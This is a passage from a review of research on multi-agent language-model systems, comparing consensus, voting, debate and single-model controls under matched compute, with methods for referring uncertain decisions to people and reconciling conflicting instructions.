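Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks and voting suits reasoning tasks. With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus led by 2.8 points on average on knowledge tasks, and voting led by 13.2 on reasoning tasks. With the 70-billion-parameter model, these leads shrank to 0.7 and 4.4 points.

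Most of voting's lead in reasoning came from the murder mysteries, because the small model had trouble following the prompt when it answered alone or by consensus. The larger model had no such trouble, and voting lost its lead. Voting had a large advantage with both models only in reading comprehension. Even there, consensus did better on questions with no answer in the text, and stricter consensus did better still. This may mean that agents who must all agree are more likely to say that there is no answer, which would be useful when no plan meets every constraint.

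The groups also differed in more than their decision rule. Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42, and only the voting agents had to write separate final solutions. These differences may explain some of the gaps in the table. Accuracy on the multi-step questions rose by about 3.3 points when Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft an answer before reading the others', and by 7.4 points when agents could see one another's solutions after each round but not discuss them.

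When agents used approval voting in a general knowledge test, 59% of discussions never reached a decision because the agents approved most of the solutions and the votes tied. Rules that force a choice avoid such ties, but they don't make agents more selective about what they approve, so an agent's approval is still weak evidence that a plan is acceptable.

In a separate test, agents challenged 99% of irrelevant answers and 75% of wrong ones, but the answers they wrote as replacements were no better overall. They also challenged fewer answers when they could read the preceding discussion, with a drop of 60% on the multi-step questions. An agent with a veto should therefore probably see the finished plan without the debate that produced it, and another agent should make the repair.

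### Agreeing on a number

Unanimity is only useful if agents can reach it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether they can in a game where no agent had any reason to disagree. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents each started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its agents ended with the same number and at least one had started with it.

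The agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. Those running on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games, and those on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Most failed groups ran out of time, and larger groups succeeded less often (33.3% with 16 agents, compared with 46.6% with 4). The larger model's success rate was 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but 59.1% when it warned that some agents might be malicious, although none were.

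These agents agreed less often than those in some of the earlier experiments, where agreement was nearly universal, but the tasks differ. Cooper and Velásquez's agents only had to accept a text that a moderator had written, while these agents had to converge on the same number with no one in charge. A one-line program that picked the lowest starting number would have succeeded every time. The models are small and come from one family, so larger ones may do better. Still, there is little reason to make agents negotiate something that a fixed rule can settle, such as which of two equally good dates to use.

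In further games, Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest agents. The saboteurs rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number, but even one greatly reduced the chance of agreement. A unanimity rule has the same weakness, because a single faulty agent can hold up everyone else.

### When to refer a question to a person

Unanimous agents can also be wrong. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated multiple-choice questions from eight professional fields. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. After three rounds of reading one another's answers, they unanimously chose a wrong answer to 469 of those (23.9%), and a system that acts whenever its agents agree would have acted on all of them.

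Wang and colleagues propose conformal social choice, a method that uses earlier questions with known answers to work out the level of support below which a person can safely ignore an option. Suppose the meeting's organiser has 99 such questions about venues and wants the right answer to stay on the list 95% of the time.

1. The agents debate each earlier question and give a probability for every option. A program averages their probabilities.
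2. The program gives each earlier question a score, which is 1 minus the average probability of the correct option. A high score means that the agents gave the right answer little support.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.90.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − 0.90, or 0.10. These options form the answer set.
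5. If the set contains one option, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a person chooses from the shortlist. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose the new question is which of four halls has step-free access throughout, and the averages are 0.78, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.03. Two halls pass the threshold, so the system asks a person, even if all the agents voted for the same hall.

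If the new question is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest earlier score, which would put the correct option in the set. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, but the sets become larger.

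But the guarantee is an average over many questions and doesn't apply to each one individually. Fewer than 95% of the answers the system acts on can be correct. If 50 of 100 questions get a single answer and all five misses fall among them, only 90% of those answers are right. The miss rate can also be higher than average for a whole field or type of question. The guarantee assumes that the designer chose the number of debate rounds in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains. It also fails if the new questions differ from the earlier ones, for instance when the organiser starts booking venues in another country.

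In the experiment, the answer sets contained the correct option about as often as guaranteed. By the last round, the agents agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions, including some where they had agreed from the start. The method would have referred 81.9% of these to a person. It would also have referred 31.9% of the 3,434 questions where the agents agreed on the correct answer, so a person would review more than two correct answers for every error caught.

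The balance varied greatly by field. In law, almost any option with some support stayed in the set, which contained 6.9 of the ten options on average. The method referred 97.5% of the unanimous errors but also 95.9% of the correct answers, so the agents would decide few questions themselves. In mathematics, it referred hardly any answers and caught only 11.4% of the unanimous errors.

A simpler rule, which acts only if the top option's average probability is at least 0.95, caught 79.4% of the errors and needlessly referred 26.8% of the correct answers. The more elaborate method is not clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its advantages are the guarantee and the shortlist. But it needs questions with known correct answers, so it could help check whether a venue is accessible but not decide whether engineering's workshop matters more than a late start.

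### When only one agent has the relevant knowledge

A vote counts every agent equally, which is a problem if one of them knows much more than the others. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams make use of such an agent, with three exercises from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after an accident. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates, and the information everyone shares points to the wrong one.

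Each team had four agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mix of the two. The researchers gave one agent the expert information. All four discussed the task for four rounds, then answered separately, and the majority answer counted as the team's. The table shows how far the rankings were from the correct ones, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team that knows who its expert is | Team of four experts |
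|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The discussion did no obvious harm, since teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone. The errors grew when three of the four lacked the expert's information, even though they knew whom to trust. On the moon task, telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference (25.4, versus 25.1 for teams that weren't told).

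The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert wanted to keep a heating unit low on the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro count such moves in about 30 conversations per task, then compared the counts with the team's shortfall (its error minus the expert's). A positive correlation in the table means that more of the behaviour went with a larger shortfall.

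| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Student Body President | Lost at Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.68 | −0.06 |
| Others propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | −0.57 | 0.20 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

On two of the tasks, compromise was associated with worse results and deference with better ones, but none of the correlations for Lost at Sea was statistically significant. These correlations can't show that compromise caused the errors, because teams may compromise more on harder problems. A causal effect is more likely given a further test on the moon task, where an automatically improved prompt that told agents to copy the expert almost exactly reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone still did better, with an error of 13.6.

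Pappu and colleagues also ran teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five benchmarks. They report that teams that didn't know which member was the expert fell up to 41.1% short of the score they would get by choosing a correct member on every question where there was one. No single model reached that score either. When the researchers told the teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. In real use, nobody would know the strongest member for each question in advance.

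An agent that alone holds a constraint is in much the same position as the expert, but compromise is even more harmful. Ranking a heating unit eighth is only somewhat wrong, whereas a half-vegan buffet breaks the rule completely. Giving extra weight to agents that argue faithfully from their roles, as the AI Council did, wouldn't reliably help, because the other agents may argue just as faithfully from theirs.

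If the constraint isn't private, the simplest remedy is to give it to every agent, as in the teams of four experts. This loses some of the benefit of dividing the instructions, but each agent can still have its own constraint to enforce. If the constraint must stay private, its holder needs a veto.

A veto also makes a team more vulnerable to a bad agent. Pappu and colleagues also gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The results were hardly worse, presumably because the other agents diluted its influence just as they had diluted the expert's. With a veto, a faulty or dishonest agent could block every plan. The menu agent should therefore be able to reject a plan only for containing cheese, which anyone can confirm with the caterer.

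## Comparison with one model given the same instructions and computation

Most of the systems described so far made several model calls, and experimenters often compared them with a single call to one model. To find out whether dividing the work among agents helped, an experimenter has to give one model all the instructions and as much computation as the group used, and decide how the model should use that computation.

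### Seven calls for one plan

Suppose three agents, representing engineering, sales and human resources, plan the one-day meeting. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each system message 200 and each reply 500. In the first round, each agent writes a draft. In the second, each agent reads all three drafts and writes a revision. A final model with its own 200-token system message then reads the three revisions and writes the plan.

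| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 3 × (1,000 + 200) = 3,600 | 1,500 |
| Second round | 3 × (1,000 + 200 + 1,500) = 8,100 | 1,500 |
| Final model | 1,000 + 200 + 1,500 = 2,700 | 500 |
| Total | 14,400 | 3,500 |

To write one draft, a single model that holds all three departments' messages reads 1,600 tokens and writes 500. It could write seven drafts with the 3,500 tokens that the group writes, and would read 11,200 tokens, still fewer than the group reads. The next table lists four ways to use roughly the group's token budget without a conversation.

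| Control | How it uses the budget | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 3,000 tokens of reasoning, then the plan | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| Checking in turn | One draft, then six checks that each rewrite it | 14,200 | 3,500 |
| Repeated sampling | Six separate drafts, then a final choice | 14,200 | 3,500 |
| Agents without conversation | Two separate drafts from each of the three agents, then a final model | 11,400 | 3,500 |

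If a group outperforms one model's single long attempt, the gain may simply come from having several tries or revising the work. One model can do the same by writing six drafts or checking one draft six times. If the group outperforms those controls too, the gain may come from giving each agent only one of the system messages. The conversation is worth the computation it uses only if the group also outperforms agents that each have one system message but never talk to each other.

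Repeated sampling usually ends in a vote, a method called self-consistency. Voting works when answers can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two plans for a meeting will rarely be identical, so a program or a final model must choose between them.

Studies also define "the same computation" differently. Some match the tokens a model spends on reasoning, and others match the number of replies. Neither measure includes the tokens the agents read, which increase quickly as agents are added because each agent reads every other agent's reply. Six agents instead of three would read 6 × (1,200 + 3,000) = 25,200 tokens in the second round alone.

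### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single-agent and multi-agent systems with matched thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. They used multi-hop questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks. These questions require a model to connect several facts, for example by identifying a museum's architect and then the architect's country of birth. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

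The single model could use the whole budget in one call. The groups split it equally among their workers, in five arrangements:

- a sequence of agents that each take one step of a plan
- agents that solve separate subtasks in parallel
- agents with roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic)
- two debaters that answer and then criticise each other
- an ensemble of independent solvers with a judge

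The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and both benchmarks.

| Thinking budget | Single model | Sequence | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
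| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single model had the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up, but with 10,000 tokens its lead over roles, debate and the ensemble was less than a point. The budgets were upper limits, and the single model used far fewer tokens. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000, it used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens per question and got 26.3% right. The ensemble reached the same accuracy with 5,571 tokens, and the debate got 24.0% right with 4,061.

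Several agents did better than one when the budget was only 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning. The messages the agents sent each other may have let them reason beyond that budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 3 to 5 points above the single model at every budget from 500 tokens up. Much of this gap closed when the researchers told the single model to list the question's ambiguities and weigh at least two interpretations before answering. The requested budget also does not strictly limit Gemini's reasoning, so debate and the single model may have used different amounts of computation.

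The single model and the sequence of agents often succeeded on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, both answered the same 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, the single model alone answered another 124, and the sequence alone another 72. Tran and Kiela found that the sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single model but more often drifted from the question's conditions. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model answered correctly, the correct answer appeared in the agents' reasoning but not in their final answer. A planning group that considers many venues could lose a constraint in the same way.

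### What the data processing inequality proves

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that agents write after reading C. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, or how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The consequence for error rates has a short proof. Suppose some rule turns the messages into an answer. Anyone who has C can produce the same messages from it, apply the same rule, and be wrong exactly as often. The lowest possible error rate with C therefore can't be higher than the lowest possible rate with M.

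If the access agent reads a venue's floor plan and reports "step-free access available", the final model can't determine whether this includes the workshop room unless it also has the floor plan.

The argument makes three assumptions:

- **The messages contain nothing from outside C.** An agent that phones the caterer, holds a private constraint or runs on a base model with other knowledge can add information that the single model lacks.
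- **The final decision depends only on the messages.** In Tran and Kiela's own systems, the final agent usually received the question as well, so a summary did not have to replace it.
- **The single model makes the best possible use of C.** Real models overlook parts of long prompts and make mistakes with what they do read.

The third assumption is the least realistic. A model's own reasoning is also generated from its context, so by the same theorem it can't add information about the answer. Yet more reasoning raised the single model's average accuracy from 29.0% to 42.6%. The theorem limits what an ideal reader could learn from a text, but real models also need computation to work out what the text implies. Only experiments can show whether one model or several would use that computation better.

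Tran and Kiela recognise that a group could outperform a single model that used its context badly enough, and they tested this with Qwen3 and a 1,000-token budget. When they masked 70% of the words in the model's reasoning, or replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, the sequence of agents did better than the single model. The single model did better when they changed only 30%, and when they inserted irrelevant sentences.

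According to the paper's appendix, this damage affected only the reasoning that the models had just written and left the question intact. The agents in the sequence could also pass each other short, undamaged messages. The results are therefore weak evidence that a group copes better with long or confusing instructions.

### Debate against nine independent answers

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with independent answering, using the same number of replies for each. In their standard debate, three agents answered, read one another's answers and revised their own twice, then voted. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. They ran both with 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

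| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| General knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tasks. It didn't beat nine independent answers on any task by more than chance could explain, and it did worse than them on the common sense task. Debate and the nine independent answers generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long because the debaters reread one another's replies.

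Ferreira and colleagues then varied one kind of difference between agents at a time, which shows what each contributes.

Ferreira and colleagues used system messages to give the agents personas with distinct reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. They chose the three personas that differed most in each model's internal representations. At the team sizes where the effect was statistically significant, accuracy on school mathematics and common sense was 2.1 to 4.4 points lower than in debate without personas. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy more, by 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 on common sense. The researchers call this loss a persona tax because it comes from having a persona at all, not from the differences between personas. The loss was smaller for more capable models.

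Eighty teams combined three different base models. Their debates averaged 88.4%, compared with 89.4% for a vote over nine answers from the same models in the same proportions. The difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61) was almost the same on a second set of problems. Mixing models was still useful, since some teams of weak models beat their best member by 10 points or more, but this happened more often with voting than with debate.

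**Sampling temperature.** Giving the answers in a vote different temperatures changed accuracy by less than half a point.

Designers should be careful when applying the persona result to systems that enforce constraints. A Zen master's style adds nothing that helps with a mathematics problem, whereas the menu agent's message contains a rule that the plan must meet. The demographic profiles used for perspectives fall somewhere in between, so designers should check that a profile doesn't make the agent worse at reading prices or timetables.

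Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. A long debate's transcript may fill the program's context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. The agents then return empty answers, which count as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points at first and by 0.06 after the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window. An experimenter should check for empty replies before concluding that a long discussion made the results worse.

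### Why talking may add nothing on average

Ferreira and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025). *Debate or Vote* models an agent's belief in the right answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Under this model, another round of debate may raise or lower the belief, but on average the belief stays the same.

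For example, suppose an agent's opinion has the weight of ten earlier answers, six of them right, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads answers from two peers, each right with probability 0.6, and gives each the same weight as each of the ten.

| Peers that are right | Probability | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.36 | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| One | 0.48 | 7/12 = 0.583 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 6/12 = 0.500 |

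The average new belief is 0.36 × 0.667 + 0.48 × 0.583 + 0.16 × 0.500 = 0.60, the same as the old one. More generally, if an agent with belief p and weight s reads m such answers, its expected new belief is (sp + mp) / (s + m) = p.

Voting can still help even if beliefs don't change. If each answer is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of nine about 73%. In this calculation, the gain comes from collecting several answers, and discussion adds nothing.

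The result depends on the agent giving right and wrong answers equal weight, its peers being right as often as its own belief implies, and nobody bringing in new evidence. If the agent can often recognise a sound argument and therefore counts every right answer twice, its average belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.63.

In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%, so discussion improved accuracy on average. Some of these corrections may have come from agents following a majority that was usually right, a gain that voting could produce without discussion. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat.

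Discussion is more likely to break the martingale when the agents can check a constraint. If the menu agent points out that the caterer's buffet includes cheese, the others can look at the menu and give the objection more weight than an ordinary opinion. It is harder to check whether 10:00 or 11:00 is the fairer start, so agents that discuss it may only be counting one another's opinions.

### Disagreement without a change of mind

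Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions with no correct answer, taken from international opinion surveys, with instructions at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Some groups used one model throughout. Others used different models from the GPT-5.6 family or combined one of those with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

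The instructions strongly affected how much agreement the models reported. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But their answers to the survey questions rarely changed. They chose the same option at the end of a discussion as at the start in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

Closer analysis of two of the models showed a smaller effect. After a peer disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B usually went from fully to partly endorsing its earlier reasoning but kept the same answer. Discussion can therefore weaken an agent's support for a position without changing its vote.

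Baltaji and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 models changed position far more. The models and tasks differ too much to say why, and Qian's models had no group to represent. If models rarely change their choice, as in the newer study, a vote before the debate will usually have the same winner as a vote after it. A designer can compare the two votes on a few past questions and drop the debate if the winners always match.

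The discussion could still improve a text that the models write together, since they can revise a plan to address an objection even when no model changes its position. Qian did not measure the quality of the answers or how well a single model would have done.

### A debate about requirements

The best counter-evidence comes from a task close to constraint checking. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of different models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. One of the three tasks was to check whether a mathematics problem written by GPT-4 met all its requirements. The models missed different errors, so always choosing the correct verdict when they disagreed would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes.

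Ordinary debates achieved little of this potential. Debaters who had to persuade a judge made overconfident claims and misstated the requirements. When debaters had to reach consensus, the stronger model often gave up a correct judgement. Chen and colleagues therefore told each debater to supply evidence the other had missed, agree with correct points and look for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checked that quoted passages appeared in the source.

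This was the only kind of debate that beat the stronger single model on average over six pairs. Chen and colleagues also report that it beat repeated sampling and voting with the same number of tokens, so the failures of ordinary debate don't rule out a better procedure.

However, their measure, the F2 score, favours checkers that raise many objections because it gives more weight to finding every error than to avoiding false alarms. If half the answers contained errors, a checker that rejected every answer would score 0.83 out of 1. A single model could also use the program that checks quotations, so a full comparison would give it that tool.

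### Reconciling the instructions for one model

Another option is to change the instructions so that one model can follow them together. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, do this by looking for constraints that interfere with each other. Their method first splits an instruction into its constraints and has the model write 11 sample answers. For each ordered pair of constraints, it then calculates

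w = (r − r′) / r

where r is how well the answers satisfy the second constraint on average, and r′ is the same average for only those answers that meet the first. Suppose 80% of draft plans have a vegan menu, but only 50% of those within the cost limit do. Then w = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.375. Any value above 0.3 counts as interference.

An algorithm selects the tree of links that connects all the constraints with the lowest total w. If two linked constraints still interfere with each other, or have no clear connection, a language model writes a bridge constraint, an extra instruction that makes them easier to satisfy together. For "comprehensive" and "within 200 words", the bridge might be to use bullet points for the key details. For the meeting, it might be to look for halls that allow outside caterers.

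This study measured constraint adherence, which most of the debate studies did not. The table shows the percentage of constraints that GPT-4o met on three benchmarks. DeCRIM is an earlier method that writes a draft, checks each constraint and repairs the failures.

| Method | IFEval | ComplexBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 78.9 | 66.7 | 73.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 | 71.5 | 77.1 |
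| Reviewing its own answer | 84.5 | 73.2 | 78.9 |
| Checking and repairing (DeCRIM) | 86.2 | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| Bridge constraints | 88.7 | 78.6 | 83.8 |

Checking and repairing achieved roughly 70% to 75% of the gain from bridge constraints. This supports using one model that checks its constraints one at a time as a control, which a group of agents should have to beat.

Zhao and colleagues put the extra computation at 24.5% on average, but this can't include 11 full sample answers for every new instruction. Those samples alone exceed the seven replies allowed to the meeting group, and a program could instead check all 11 and keep the best. Eleven answers are also few for estimating interference. If six of them met the cost limit, changing the menu in one of those six would move r′ by 17 points.

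The study's task-level scores can't be used to measure full compliance. They are slightly higher than the constraint-level scores on every benchmark, which shouldn't be possible when each constraint is either met or not.

*SkillFusion* saves computation by reconciling the instructions only once. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, work with skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that different people have written. Language models extract the rules from each skill, note when each rule applies and compare rules that might affect one another. They sort the problems into three kinds:

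- **Hard conflicts** require incompatible actions. The merged skill specifies when each rule applies or which one has priority.
- **Soft conflicts** pull in different directions, such as short code and extensive comments. The merged skill contains a new rule that respects both.
- **Redundant rules** repeat each other. The merged skill keeps the more specific one.

A second model reviews classifications with low confidence. One model can then use the merged skill for any number of tasks.

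On benchmarks for spreadsheets, websites and software repair, success rates were 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points higher with merged skills than with skills that a model had rewritten, criticised and revised in three calls. Merging cost nearly twice as much, but it only had to be done once for each set of skills. The advantage of merging over loading the original skills together grew with the number of constraints. In programming tasks with 20 constraints, the success rate was 70.6% with the original skills and 82.5% with the merged one. With 140 constraints, it was 27.9% with the original skills and 70.8% with the merged one.

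These figures measure how many solutions worked and don't show whether the rules were followed. On the spreadsheet tasks, compliance as rated by a model was 62.3% with the merged skill and 62.1% with the skills placed one after another. Each method was rated on its own instructions, so even this comparison is rough. In a check of 300 pairs of rules, the merging process missed 10 of the 60 incompatible pairs and wrongly flagged 9 compatible ones.

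For an organisation that plans many meetings, merging the departments' rules once is an attractive alternative to a debate before each meeting. People could review the merged rules and decide which department should give way where two conflict. The method still uses several language models, but only to prepare the rules.

### Mixing roles inside one model

*One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces written roles with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a particular direction. Its system, Mixture of Roles, starts with one vector for each of seven roles, such as mathematician, skeptic and doctor. A small trained component combines several vectors for each question, and the model then answers once.

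With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy on five question benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.3%, the same as the best of four multi-agent systems. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 71.5%, compared with 69.7% for the model alone and 72.4% for the best multi-agent system. Zeng and colleagues report that it used about one-twentieth as many tokens as the multi-agent systems.

They trained the component but not the multi-agent systems, so some of the benefit may come from training. The approach also suits constraints poorly, because designers can't read a combination of vectors to confirm that it contains a €6,000 limit. Using the approach requires access to the model's internal activity.

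### From known answers to constraints

The matched comparisons show that making several attempts can explain much of the apparent benefit of debate. This should also hold for hard constraints, because a program can check each attempt. If one draft meets all twelve of a plan's constraints with probability 0.54, as in the earlier calculation, the probability that at least one of seven independent drafts does so is 1 − 0.46⁷, or 99.6%. In practice the chance is lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same difficult instruction, as Qi and colleagues' results suggest. For example, it might never propose a hall that allows outside caterers, in which case more drafts would help little.

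The evidence from multi-hop questions applies less well to work that can be split and checked separately. A multi-hop question needs one connected line of reasoning, so dividing it can lose information. In *EditPPT*, by contrast, the specialists beat a single agent that read more tokens, so extra computation can't explain their better results. DiscernBench is closer to the multi-hop questions, since dividing its criteria lowered average accuracy.

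None of these studies compared a conversing group with all four controls on a task with many hard constraints. The meeting would be a simple test, because a program can check the cost and end time of every plan, and the suppliers can confirm the access and the menu. The experimenter would report how often the plans in each condition met all four constraints and how many tokens the models read and wrote.

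Tests with known answers are least useful for judging how well a system reconciles perspectives. In the AI Council, using different base models produced more disagreement about contested policies, but a score for correct answers doesn't measure that disagreement. Such a score also doesn't show whether a plan treats the sales staff fairly. To measure fairness, an experimenter would have to show people from each department two plans, one from the group and one from a single model that also gets seven calls, and ask which event they would rather attend.
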